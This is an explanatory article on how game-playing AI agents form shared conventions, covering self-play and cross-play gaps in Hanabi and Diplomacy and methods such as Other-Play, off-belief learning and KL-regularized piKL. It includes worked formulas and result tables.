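# Human-regularized policies and pretraining priors as a source of shared conventions

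## What are conventions, and why does self-play produce private ones?

A convention is a shared way of acting or signalling that works because others follow it, though a different one would have worked too. Drivers in the United States keep to the right, and drivers in Japan keep to the left. Neither side is better, but drivers on the same road must follow the same rule to avoid deadly collisions. Artificial agents need conventions whenever they must coordinate with a partner whose next move they cannot see. An agent that has learned a game only by playing with copies of itself tends to develop conventions that nobody else shares, so it plays very well with its copies and badly with humans.

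Researchers have looked for better conventions in records of human behavior. A human-regularized policy comes from training or planning that penalizes an agent for deviating from a model of how people play. A pretraining prior is what a language model has learned from human text before fine-tuning for a task, and this may include human conventions. Both ideas grew out of a problem in game theory, and most of the early evidence comes from the tabletop games Hanabi and Diplomacy.

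### Coordination problems

The received account of convention is David Lewis's, from 1969. Lewis took a convention to be, in the summary of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), an arbitrary and self-perpetuating solution to a coordination problem that keeps recurring. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road face the simplest such problem. Both receive the payoff shown:

| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
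|---|---|---|
| **You keep left** | 1 | 0 |
| **You keep right** | 0 | 1 |

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, such as "always keep right". A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing policy alone. "Both left" and "both right" are equilibria, and nothing in the table favors either. Lewis's full definition of a convention also requires, among other things, common knowledge that everyone conforms, and philosophers have criticized nearly every clause of it. The part that matters for game-playing agents is that there are several solutions and the choice among them is arbitrary.

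Signals work the same way. In Lewis's signalling game, one player sees which of two states holds and sends one of two signals. The other player sees only the signal and picks one of two acts, and both earn a point if the act fits the state. Two codes earn the point every time: signal *a* for the first state and *b* for the second, or the reverse. But if the sender uses one code and the receiver uses the other, they always fail, whereas they would succeed half the time if the receiver ignored the signal and guessed.

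*Convention for One* (2026) argues that a single person can have a convention, though philosophers have mostly supposed that it takes a group. In one of its examples, Kate wakes at night and cannot remember whether she has taken her pill, so she starts tipping the bottle over once she has. The tipped bottle is a signal to her later self, and she could just as well have chosen the opposite code. A visitor who noticed the bottle would learn nothing from it. Agents that learn alone can likewise develop signals that outsiders don't understand.

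### Self-play and cross-play

In self-play, a single learning algorithm controls every seat in the game and adjusts all the players' policies together to raise their score. In the signalling game, the signals mean nothing at the start. By chance, the sender uses *a* slightly more often in the first state, so the receiver gains by answering *a* with the first act. The sender then gains by using *a* even more often in that state, and after enough rounds the code is fixed. Another run, starting from different random numbers, can settle on the opposite code, and both runs end with a perfect score.

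To detect the difference one has to mix the runs. Write A₁ and A₂ for the first-seat and second-seat policies from training run A, and J for the expected score of a pair. The self-play score of run A is J(A₁, A₂). The cross-play score of two runs, as Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define it for two players, is

XP(A, B) = ½ [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)].

A large gap between average self-play and average cross-play scores means that the agents depend on conventions peculiar to their own training run. The runs usually differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance events of training, so they may not represent agents built by different people. Wolski and colleagues tested this for Other-Play, a method that discourages agents from relying on distinctions that the rules leave arbitrary. They built 11 working versions of it and trained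 eight seeds of each on the cooperative card game Yokai. The average cross-play score was 4.89 within a version and 4.85 between versions, so seeds were a fair proxy for separately built agents, at least for that method and game.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, introduced the term zero-shot coordination for cooperating with a partner never met in training. The agents' designers may agree beforehand on a learning method, but not on how the agents should play. In the paper's example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play controls both players, so it settles on one of the nine and scores 1. Agents from two separate runs pick the same lever only a ninth of the time, for an expected score of 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one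 that strangers could agree on from the rules alone, but self-play never chooses it.

People in that situation would look for another cue and perhaps choose the lever nearest the door. That lever would be a focal point, an option people choose without communicating because it stands out to all of them. Strict zero-shot coordination rules out labels such as "nearest the door". This makes the problem mathematically clean, but it leaves out much of how human strangers coordinate.

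### Why the trouble does not arise in chess

Self-play has been famously successful in chess, Go and poker, where private conventions did no harm because of a property of two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the game is worth *v* to the first player under best play. An equilibrium policy for the first player secures at least *v* on average whatever the opponent does, and an equilibrium policy for the second player holds the first to at most *v*. Pairing policies from two different equilibria therefore still gives *v* on average. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) calls such equilibria interchangeable. An agent that has found any one of them can safely play a stranger, because its guarantee holds even if the stranger fails to follow its play.

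No policy in the driving game has such a guarantee. Keeping right scores 1 if the other driver also keeps right and 0 otherwise. More computation does not help, because even a flawless learner could converge on "both left" in a country that drives on the right. Some equilibria are also poor. Bard and colleagues describe one in which players don't signal because their partners ignore signals, and ignore signals because their partners don't send any, so neither player can escape it alone.

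*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives language as the clearest example. Agents trained by self-play on a cooperative game, with a free channel for messages and no human data, "would almost certainly not converge to using English". English is one of endlessly many codes that distinguish the same situations and earn the same score, so the agents would have no reason to settle on it. The same applies to conventions that don't involve words, which is why even a game as small as Hanabi can expose the problem.

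### Hanabi and what happened to SAD

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who hold their cards facing outward so that each sees everyone's hand but their own. The 50 cards come in five colors and ranks 1 to 5. Together the players try to build one stack per color in ascending order, scoring a point per card, for a maximum of 25. On each turn a player does one of three things:

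- gives a hint, which points out all the cards of one color or one rank in another player's hand and uses up one of eight shared information tokens;
- discards a card, which recovers a token;
- plays a card, which costs the team one of its three lives if the card does not fit a stack.

Losing the third life ends the game. Under the official rules the team then scores zero, but some researchers let it keep its points, which matters when comparing results.

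Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to fully identify the 25 cards it hopes to play. Good teams therefore make each hint convey more than its literal content. For example, they may agree to point out a card's color only if the card is playable. Keen players have written down whole systems of such agreements.

The Simplified Action Decoder, or SAD, was the strongest learning agent for Hanabi when Hu and colleagues used it in their Other-Play experiments. They trained 12 SAD models, using four slightly different neural network designs with three seeds each, and had every pair play 10,000 games. The models averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with the partners they had trained with, but only 2.52 with one another. In one mismatch the researchers identified, an agent hinted a particular color to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took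 the hint to mean "play your second card".

How far the score falls depends on how different the runs are. A published self-play agent from the same line of work scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with versions that differed only in seed. These runs had come to agree with one another, but not with people. When Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club play with this agent, the teams averaged only 9.15 points, even though they kept their points after losing all their lives, which happened in 85% of games.

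Later work widened the gap between these two kinds of agreement. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, trained agents by ordinary self-play with different entropy bonuses, which reward agents for keeping their choice of actions spread out. With a small bonus, the four-player agents scored 24.59 when paired with themselves and 0.31 when paired with agents from other runs. A bonus five times larger raised the score across runs to 24.10, because it kept the runs from committing to arbitrary choices early on. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, then paired two-player high-entropy agents with the Will-Hanabi bot, a community-built program that follows conventions human players use.

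| Agent | With itself | Across runs | With people or human conventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD, varied networks and seeds | 23.97 | 2.52 | not tested |
| Published self-play agent, seeds only | 23.99 | 20.99 | 9.15 (club players) |
| Low entropy bonus, four players | 24.59 | 0.31 | not tested |
| High entropy bonus, two players | 24.48 | 24.43 | 4.41 (Will-Hanabi bot) |

In the last row, cross-play between runs is nearly perfect, but the score with the bot, which earns 21.05 with its own copy, is still very low. Agents need high cross-play scores to work with strangers, but such scores do not show that they have the strangers' conventions. The entropy bonus also does not work in every game. In Yokai, Forkel and colleagues could close the gap only with a bonus so large that the agents no longer learned to play effectively. In the figures Chirra and colleagues collected, ordinary self-play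 scores 7.5 with itself and 1.6 across runs in Yokai, and 154 and −55 in one kitchen of the cooperative cooking game Overcooked V2.

### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a seven-player game that mixes cooperation with conflict. Players compete for a majority of the map's 34 supply centers, which they capture by moving units into them. Each turn, all players simultaneously order their units to hold, move, convoy another unit or support another unit's action. A unit can support a rival's unit, and since a player acting alone makes little progress, alliances decide games. If nobody wins outright, one common scoring system divides the points in proportion to the square of each player's center count.

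In the full game of Diplomacy, players negotiate in private before each turn, and their promises aren't binding. In the no-press version, they can't exchange messages and must infer one another's intentions from their moves. Conventions matter even there, because a human ally has expectations about what a friendly move looks like. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues note that DORA, an earlier self-play agent, was superhuman in a two-player version of the game but did poorly in the seven-player game when playing with anyone other than copies of itself.

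### Copying people, and measuring the distance from them

If the rules do not determine a convention, an agent cannot work out which one people use by reasoning about the rules. It can try to do without conventions, as in off-belief learning, or it can get them from people. The direct way to get them is behavioral cloning, which trains a policy to predict the actions in a record of human behavior by maximizing the probability it assigns to them. The clone learns the mistakes in the record along with the conventions. Bakhtin and colleagues note that in chess, Go and Diplomacy, clones play worse than the people they imitate.

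One would therefore like to improve on the clone without wandering off from it, and for this one needs a measure of how far a policy has wandered. The usual choice is KL divergence. For an agent's policy π and a fixed anchor policy τ, usually cloned from humans, it is

KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) · ln [π(a) / τ(a)],

summed over the available actions *a*. Suppose people who meet in a corridor pass on the right nine times in ten, and the anchor has learned as much, so that τ gives 0.9 to "right" and 0.1 to "left".

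| Agent's policy (right, left) | KL divergence from the anchor |
|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 1.76 |

The third row, for instance, is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or −0.29 + 0.80. Dropping the rare human action produces a small divergence, while adopting the opposite convention produces a large one. The divergence is infinite if the agent takes an action to which the anchor gives no probability. The measure is not symmetric, so exchanging π and τ in the third row gives a different value, 0.37. The algorithm piKL subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the agent's reward, so departing from human play benefits the agent only if it raises the reward by more than it raises the penalty.

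### Four meanings of "grounded"

This literature uses the word "grounded" in several easily confused senses, two of which are nearly opposite. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) uses it for what an observation reveals under the rules alone. If a partner in Hanabi indicates that a card is green, the rules guarantee that it is green, so its color is grounded information. The inference that the card is also playable is not grounded, however reliable it is, because it depends on the partner's habits.

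Research on dialogue uses "grounding" for something people do together. *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* (2021) contrasts the cognitive science sense, building up common ground so that communication succeeds, with the sense common in language processing, linking concepts to a context such as an image or a knowledge base. A player who asked "do you mean I should play it?" would be grounding in the cognitive science sense, as would one who acknowledged a message. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues' *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), which introduced the negotiating agent Cicero, uses the language-processing sense: a message is grounded if it fits the conversation so far and the state of the board.

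In claims about language models, "grounded" can also mean that a model uses words and signals with the meanings people give them. Such a model takes "green" to mean the color because English speakers use the word that way, and if enough Hanabi players have written online that a color hint means "play this", the model may have learned that too. Both meanings are conventions, so grounding in this sense consists of conventions, whereas an agent grounded in the sense of off-belief learning uses none.

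## How can agents coordinate without relying on conventions?

Agents that don't know a partner's conventions can still act on grounded information, which is valid whoever the partner is. Off-belief learning trains agents to do this. They learn to infer from past moves only what the rules reveal, while assuming that future play will be competent. Other-Play, published a year earlier, addresses only conventions that depend on interchangeable labels, such as which of several identical levers to pull.

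### The cat-and-dog game

In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu and colleagues compared training methods on a game small enough to solve by hand. Alice sees a pet, which is a cat or a dog with equal probability. A barrier hides the pet from Bob, but he can see a light bulb that Alice controls. Alice acts first, then Bob, and they share all payoffs.

| Player | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | turn the light on, or leave it off | 0 |
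| Alice | remove the barrier, so that Bob sees the pet | −5 |
| Alice | bail out, which ends the game | 1 |
| Bob | guess the pet | 10 if right, −10 if wrong |
| Bob | bail out | 0.5 |

Using the light loses no points, but it has no meaning under the rules. If Alice and Bob share a code, such as "on" for a cat, they score 10. If they hold opposite codes, Bob guesses wrong every time and they score −10. Removing the barrier deducts 5 points but lets Bob see the pet, so they safely score 10 − 5 = 5.

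Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents by self-play and then paired each run's Alice with every run's Bob. All the agents had learned to use the light. About half the pairings scored 10 and the rest −10, so agents from different runs would average roughly 0 together, which is worse than bailing out at once. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that language models often resort to arbitrary light codes too.

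### Other-Play

Other-Play makes such codes unprofitable during training. It relies on symmetries, which are relabelings of a game's states, observations and actions that leave its workings and rewards unchanged. Swapping "on" with "off" is a symmetry of the cat-and-dog game. Self-play maximizes J(A₁, A₂), the score of the two policies as trained. Other-Play maximizes the average of

J(A₁, φ(A₂))

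over all symmetries φ, where φ(A₂) is the second player's policy after relabeling. A light code earns 10 under half the relabelings and −10 under the other half, for an average of 0. Removing the barrier earns 5 under all of them, so Other-Play chooses it.

At the start of every game, the training program randomly relabels the game separately for each agent. In Hanabi it shuffles the colors, so one agent's red may be the other's blue, and a code such as "red means discard" stops working. Hu and colleagues argued that if designers cannot agree on labels, no learning rule they could agree on would do better than Other-Play. If one designer uses it, the other cannot gain by using a different rule.

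That argument is incomplete because Other-Play can have several optimal policies that fail when paired with each other. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives an example in which two agents choose levers twice and lose a point whenever they fail to match. If they match in the first round, they can both repeat their choice or both switch. Either plan works if both follow it, but no relabeling of the levers turns "repeat" into "switch". Two Other-Play agents may therefore settle on different plans and fail to match in the second round.

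Separate Other-Play runs can also settle on incompatible conventions in Hanabi. To tell a partner to play a card, an agent can hint its rank or its color, and ranks and colors are not interchangeable under the rules. Most Other-Play runs settle on rank, but one of the 12 runs in the original experiments settled on color and played poorly with the others.

Designers also have to list the symmetries before training. In Hanabi, they can simply permute the colors. In Yōkai, cards also move on a grid, and finding every symmetry of such a game is generally intractable, so *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) used only color permutations and grid rotations.

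### Separating the past from the future

Off-belief learning starts from a fixed policy π₀, usually one that selects legal actions at random, and computes a new policy π₁ without needing a list of symmetries. At every turn, an agent following π₁ assumes that all past actions came from π₀ and that all future actions will come from π₁.

An agent's beliefs depend on how it assumes its partner chose past actions. Suppose a green card in a player's hand has a one in four chance of being playable, and the partner hints that it is green. If the player assumes the partner hints colors only for playable cards, the chance rises to 1. If the player assumes the partner hints at random, the chance stays at one in four, because a random partner would give the hint just as often for an unplayable card, and the player learns only the color.

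To write this down, let *h* be everything one player has seen and done, and let *w* be a complete history of the game, including the hidden cards. B₀(*w* | *h*) is the probability of *w* given *h* if everyone has played π₀. V₁(*w*) is the expected score from *w* onward if everyone plays π₁. The player's counterfactual value is

V(*h*) = Σ B₀(*w* | *h*) · V₁(*w*),

summed over the histories *w* that fit what the player has seen. It is counterfactual because the players have not really been following π₀. The value of a single action *a* is

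Q(*h*, *a*) = Σ B₀(*w* | *h*) · [reward for *a* in *w* + expected V₁ of the history that follows].

The new policy favors actions with high values:

π₁(*a* | *h*) = exp(Q(*h*, *a*)/T) / Σ exp(Q(*h*, *b*)/T),

where the sum runs over all available actions *b*. The temperature T sets how strongly the policy favors the best action. As T approaches zero, the agent almost always takes it.

The cat-and-dog game can now be solved backward, with a random π₀ and a low temperature:

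- If Bob sees only the light, he assumes that a random Alice set it, so a cat and a dog remain equally likely. A guess is worth ½ · 10 − ½ · 10 = 0, and he bails out for 0.5.
- If Bob sees the pet, he names it for 10.
- Alice expects Bob to do exactly this. Using the light is worth 0.5, bailing out is worth 1, and removing the barrier is worth 5.

Alice gives up points to remove the barrier because this shows Bob a fact she expects him to use. She cannot send him a coded message instead, because he would treat it as noise. In the experiment, off-belief agents scored 5 both with their training partners and with agents from other runs.

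### What the theorems establish

Hu and colleagues proved four theorems about exact off-belief learning, in games where players take turns and the number of moves has a limit.

For any π₀ and any temperature T above zero, there is exactly one π₁ (Theorem 1). The proof works backward from the end of the game. At the last move, the value of each action depends only on the rules and on beliefs computed from π₀. Both are fixed, so the policy at that move is fixed too. This fixes the values one move earlier, and so on back to the start. Actions of equal value get equal probability, so ties don't allow more than one policy. Designers who independently compute π₁ from the same π₀ and T therefore get compatible agents. Self-play has no such fixed beliefs, because what Bob should believe depends on how Alice plays, which in turn depends on what Bob will do.

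By Theorem 2, the new policy is at least nearly as good as the old one:

J(π₁) ≥ J(π₀) − t·T/e,

where *t* is the greatest possible number of moves and *e* is about 2.718. The allowance exists because a policy with a positive temperature sometimes takes an inferior action. It shrinks to nothing as T does. With 80 moves and a temperature of 0.01, it is about 0.3 points. The guarantee is weak when π₀ is random, but it matters when the method runs repeatedly, with each new policy serving as the next π₀.

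The first policy, π₁, need not be an equilibrium, because a player who knew the partner was actually following π₁ might be able to infer more from the partner's moves. But if repeating the method leads to a policy that the method maps to itself, then by Theorem 3 no player can gain more than *t*·T/*e* by deviating at any point in the game.

Theorem 4 shows that if π₀ ignores private information, then as T approaches zero, π₁ becomes an optimal grounded policy, the best possible play for agents that draw no inferences from one another's habits. This happens because π₀ would have taken the past actions with the same probability in every situation the player considers possible, so those probabilities cancel when the player calculates its beliefs.

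### How cognitive hierarchies differ

Building up from random play is an older idea in behavioral economics. In a cognitive hierarchy, level 0 plays at random, and each higher level plays a best response to the levels below it. A best response is the policy that scores highest with those partners. In a variant called k-level reasoning, each level responds only to the level directly below it.

A first-level player in such a hierarchy expects random moves in the future as well as in the past. In the cat-and-dog game, a random Bob is equally likely to guess right, guess wrong or bail out, for an average of 0.17. Removing the barrier is therefore worth −4.83 to a first-level Alice, so she bails out for 1. A first-level Bob would name the pet if he could see it. But removing the barrier would have a higher expected score than bailing out only if a second-level Alice were at least about 60% sure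 that she was facing him rather than a random Bob. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the hierarchy skipped the grounded solution and went straight to arbitrary light codes at its higher levels.

K-level reasoning did much better in Hanabi once researchers changed how they trained it. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2021) first trained five levels one after another, and level-5 agents from different runs scored 17.17 when paired with each other. Each level had adapted too closely to the frozen partner below it. Level-5 agents scored 22.77 with the level-4 agent they had trained with, but 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. They lost all their lives in about 20% of games with those agents, compared with 0.4% with their own training partner.

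When the researchers trained all five levels simultaneously, the fifth level's score across runs rose to 22.14. Adding a final agent, trained as a best response to the whole hierarchy, raised it to 23.29. Cui and colleagues attribute the benefit of simultaneous training to the partner still learning, which makes it behave more randomly on average than a finished one. Its actions carry less hidden information, so the agent above it has to rely more on what the rules reveal. Simultaneous training thus has some of the effect that off-belief learning gets from a random π₀.

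### Training with fictitious transitions

Hanabi has far too many histories for exact calculation, so Hu and colleagues used neural networks. They began with a belief model, which learns from games played by π₀. It sees one player's history and predicts the cards in that player's hand, from the oldest to the newest. They then trained π₁ as follows:

1. The agent whose turn it is chooses an action, and the real game continues.
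2. The belief model draws a possible hand for that agent, which replaces the real hand in a copy of the game.
3. The agent takes the same action in the copy, and its partner replies there using the current version of π₁.
4. The learning algorithm adds the rewards from these two moves to the estimated value of the agent's next turn in the copy. It uses the total to correct its estimate of the action's value.

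The move in the copy is called the fictitious transition, and it suppresses conventions. For example, a partner might start hinting red to mean "play your second card". In the real game the second card is playable, so ordinary learning would reward the agent for playing it, and the convention would take hold. In the copy, the second card comes from a model trained on games in which hints had no such meaning, so it is often unplayable, and the agent loses a life if it plays it.

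Hu and colleagues considered simpler designs. One would let π₀ play the opening part of each game and then hand over to π₁. This works in principle, but learning would be very slow because random play rarely reaches the positions that good players reach. Another design would give the grounded beliefs to an ordinary self-play agent as an extra input. That would not work, because the agents would still develop conventions and the beliefs would lose their meaning.

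### Results in Hanabi

Level 1 starts from a random π₀, level 2 uses level 1 as its π₀, and so on. Hu and colleagues trained five runs of each method and evaluated each on 5,000 games. Teams that lost all their lives scored zero. They also paired the agents with three unfamiliar partners. Rank Bot is an Other-Play agent that signals through ranks, Color Bot is an agent they trained to signal through colors, and Clone Bot imitates human players from an online board game site.

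| Agent | With itself | Across runs | Rank Bot | Color Bot | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

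Level 1 scores almost 21 of the 25 points in Hanabi without conventions. Its play also looks grounded, since more than 60% of the cards it played had a known color and rank. For another 28%, only the rank was known, but inspection showed that those cards were safe whatever their color, like a 1 at the start of the game. Level 1 hints so freely that it often runs short of information tokens, and late in the game it sometimes risks a spare life by playing a card about which nothing is known.

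The most important comparison with Other-Play is in the last column. Other-Play matches level 4 in self-play, but with Clone Bot it scores only half as much as level 4 does. Its high score with Rank Bot means little, because Rank Bot was one of the five Other-Play runs. Even so, level 4 falls well short of the 21.01 that Clone Bot scores with a copy of itself. In the three-player game, level 4 scored 23.02 across runs and Other-Play scored 17.36, but their scores with Clone Bot were closer, at 13.88 and 12.18.

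### How higher levels bring conventions back

A level-1 agent treats its partner's moves as random, but it regularly shares useful facts and avoids bad plays itself. A level-2 agent interprets its partner's past moves as level-1 play, so it can use these habits to infer what the partner knows. If the partner passes up a move that looked promising, for instance, the level-2 agent infers that the partner probably knows a reason not to make it.

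Some of these inferences become conventions. Hu and colleagues found that level-1 agents hint a card's color first in some situations and its rank first in others, depending on which leaves the partner more likely to hold a playable card. The next belief model learns this pattern, so the order of the hints also starts to convey information. Later levels reinforce the pattern and add finer ones. By level 4, the agents play fewer fully known cards and rely about equally on color and rank, as Clone Bot does.

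These conventions come from reasoning that is the same in every training run, whereas self-play conventions depend on accidents early in training. Rational Speech Acts, a theory of human communication, has a similar structure. It starts with a listener who takes words literally, then adds speakers and listeners who reason about the level below. An agent's designer can choose how many levels to train, which may help with human partners, since people usually reason only a few steps deep.

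However, the resulting conventions may not be the ones people use. Each further level raised the score with Color Bot, but with Rank Bot the score fell after level 2. Chirra and colleagues later found that the original level-4 agents scored 19.70 with newer bots trained on human games, but only 5.19 with the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows human conventions. A six-level version built on a different learning algorithm did better across runs, at 24.32, but worse with the human-trained bots, at 14.92. The two versions differ in more than depth, so the drop can't be attributed to the extra levels alone, but it does show that some of the original agents' success with human-like partners came from implementation details.

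### Errors and costs

The uniqueness theorem assumes exact calculation, but trained networks only approximate it. In the cat-and-dog game, runs of off-belief learning began to diverge at higher levels, which Hu and colleagues attribute to situations that seldom occur in training. A level-1 Alice almost always removes the barrier, so the next level has few examples from which to learn what the light means. A slight accidental imbalance in those examples can bring back an arbitrary code, because Bob needs little confidence to guess. If *p* is the probability he gives to the likelier pet, a guess has an expected reward of 20*p* − 10, which exceeds the 0.5 for bailing out once *p* passes 0.525. Hu and colleagues suggest raising the temperature or strengthening the regularization to fix this.

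Belief models have a related weakness because each learns from games at one level but is used to interpret games at the next, where unfamiliar positions come up. In *Off-Team Learning*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) deliberately made the problem worse by using a two-life version of Hanabi that did not filter out impossible hands. The usual belief model then produced a valid hand at only about 83% of time steps. Training it partly on the next level's games raised this to more than 99.5%.

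The method also needs a simulator that can continue the game from an imagined position, which k-level reasoning does not. It also takes a lot of compute. Forkel and colleagues report more than 240 hours on one graphics processor for a single six-level run in two-player Hanabi, compared with just over 40 for self-play with a high entropy bonus. Self-play with the bonus also scored slightly higher across runs, at 24.45 against 24.30 for their version of off-belief learning.

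Forkel and colleagues also found that the entropy bonus can fail when the penalty for removing the barrier in the cat-and-dog game is larger. With a penalty of 3, agents with a large enough bonus found the grounded solution, worth 7. With a penalty of 8, that solution is still worth 2, but the agents bailed out for 1. A bonus large enough to prevent light codes also made Bob's guesses too unreliable for Alice to accept the larger penalty. Off-belief learning at a low temperature avoids this, because Alice expects Bob to name the pet correctly almost every time.

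### Yokai, and adapting during a game

For five years, researchers had applied off-belief learning to only one full-sized game. Ruhdorfer and colleagues then implemented it for Yokai, in which players try to group face-down cards by color. On each turn, a player looks privately at two cards, moves one card, and reveals or places a hint. Players can end the game early for a much higher score, but they get almost nothing if the cards are not yet grouped.

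In the nine-card version, level 4 scored 4.5 with itself and 2.8 across runs. The cross-run score is higher than that of ordinary self-play (1.6) but lower than those of self-play with a high entropy bonus (4.1) and Other-Play (4.8). It is also far below the scores of the coding agents that Chirra and colleagues tested, the best of which reached 7.3.

The rules for hints may explain part of this. A Hanabi hint is always true, so even a random partner's hint is informative. In Yokai, a player may place a hint on a card of the wrong color, so a random partner's hint reveals nothing about the card. Correct hints earn points, which gives level-1 agents a reason to place them truthfully and level-2 agents a reason to believe them, but much of the useful information enters only at the higher levels, where errors accumulate. Yokai's cards also change position, and players must judge what their partner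 knows before ending the game. Hanabi's truthful hints probably made the method look more effective than it is.

People can also learn a partner's habits, or settle on new ones, during a game. Hu and colleagues say their method does not capture this. Off-belief agents interpret every partner's past moves through the same fixed policy, no matter how much evidence shows that the partner plays differently. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) criticizes both Other-Play and off-belief learning more broadly for relying on coordination to emerge once training suppresses arbitrary conventions. It proposes that agents coordinate on what they are both attending to in the game.

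### Simultaneous moves

The theorems don't cover games in which players move at the same time. In the driving game there are no past actions to reinterpret, so off-belief learning reduces to self-play and can settle on either side of the road. Hu and colleagues suggest treating one driver as moving first, without letting the other see the move. The second driver then assumes the first driver's move came from π₀. This makes the result unique, but it can depend on which driver the designers put first.

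A unique policy can still score poorly. If π₀ is random, the second driver has no reason to prefer either side and picks at random, so the pair scores 0.5 on average. In the lever game, the second player expects the first to choose each of the ten levers with equal probability, so a 1-point lever is worth 0.1 and the 0.9-point lever 0.09. The second player therefore picks among the nine 1-point levers, the first player anticipates this and does the same, and they score 0.11 on average. Other-Play scores 0.9 because it accounts for the nine levers being indistinguishable.

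The outcome in the driving game changes if π₀ is not random. Suppose it imitates drivers who keep right nine times in ten. The second driver assumes the first driver has probably gone right and goes right too. The first driver expects this and also goes right, and at a low temperature the pair scores almost 1. With a π₀ learned from drivers in Japan, both would keep left.

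## How does a penalty for leaving human play preserve human conventions?

Off-belief learning can take in a human convention only through π₀, the policy it uses to interpret past moves. A more direct approach is to reward an agent for playing well and penalize it for playing unlike people. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) presents piKL, an algorithm based on this idea. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, had already used such a penalty during training, mainly to help it explore and to keep its strategies diverse. piKL instead applies the penalty while the agent plans its move, to make its play more human.

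### The penalized reward

Each player chooses the policy π that maximizes

[expected reward of π] − λ · KL(π ‖ τ),

where τ is the anchor policy, a clone of human players, and λ is the anchor strength. At λ = 0 only the reward counts. At a very large λ the agent simply plays like the clone.

Suppose for now that the other players' behavior is fixed, so that each action *a* has a known expected reward Q(*a*). The agent then has to maximize

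Σ π(*a*) · Q(*a*) − λ Σ π(*a*) · ln [π(*a*)/τ(*a*)].

At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one action to another cannot raise this total. That is only possible if Q(*a*) − λ ln [π(*a*)/τ(*a*)] has the same value for every action, which gives

π(*a*) = τ(*a*) · exp(Q(*a*)/λ) / Σ τ(*b*) · exp(Q(*b*)/λ).

The formula for π₁ in off-belief learning has the same form, except that it uses the temperature T in place of λ and has no anchor policy. Language-model training also commonly uses a penalty for leaving an anchor policy.

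The result is easier to read as the odds between two actions:

π(*a*)/π(*b*) = [τ(*a*)/τ(*b*)] · exp([Q(*a*) − Q(*b*)]/λ).

The agent starts from the human odds and multiplies them by a factor that depends on the difference in reward. In the corridor where people pass on the right nine times in ten, the factor is 1 if both sides are equally good, so the agent also passes on the right nine times in ten. The penalty thus preserves human conventions when the reward doesn't favor one option over another. The agent would pass on the left half the time only if doing so were worth λ ln 9, or about 2.2λ, more than passing on the right. An action that the anchor never takes keeps a probability of zero, however good it is.

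The penalty weight λ is in the same units as the reward, so the same value has different effects in different games. Jacob and colleagues used values of 0.1 or less in Diplomacy, where scores run from 0 to 1, and up to 50 in Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25.

The anchor also has to stay the same. If a designer ran the method *k* times, using the latest policy as the new anchor each time, and the action values did not change, the final policy would be proportional to τ(*a*) · exp(*k*Q(*a*)/λ). This is equivalent to dividing λ by *k*, so the human odds would soon have little influence. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) keeps the original clone as its anchor throughout for this reason. Many learning algorithms also penalize distance from their own previous policy, and *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (2022)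 combines both penalties in one update. The penalty on the previous policy makes each step smaller but does not hold the agent near any particular way of playing.

### Finding an equilibrium

In a real game Q is not known in advance, because it depends on the other players, who are adapting too. Jacob and colleagues therefore modified hedge, an older algorithm that moves probability toward actions that would have earned more so far. Their version, piKL-hedge, simulates all the players before the agent makes its real move. In each iteration, every simulated player does the following:

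1. It calculates Q(*a*), the average reward that action *a* would have earned against the moves the others made in earlier iterations.
2. It sets π(*a*) proportional to exp([Q(*a*) + λ ln τ(*a*)] / (κ + λ)), where κ is a temperature that shrinks toward zero as the iterations go on.
3. It draws a move from this policy and observes the moves the others have drawn.

Once κ is negligible, step 2 becomes the formula derived above. The agent's policy is the average over all iterations.

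The guarantees are based on regret, which is how much more a player would have earned, penalties included, by using the best single policy from the start. Jacob and colleagues proved that total regret in piKL-hedge grows only logarithmically with the number of iterations, whatever the other players do, so the average regret tends to zero. Their proof required a small enough learning rate, a condition that Bakhtin and colleagues later removed.

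A bound on the distance from the anchor follows. If D is the range of possible rewards, then after many iterations

KL(π ‖ τ) ≤ D/λ.

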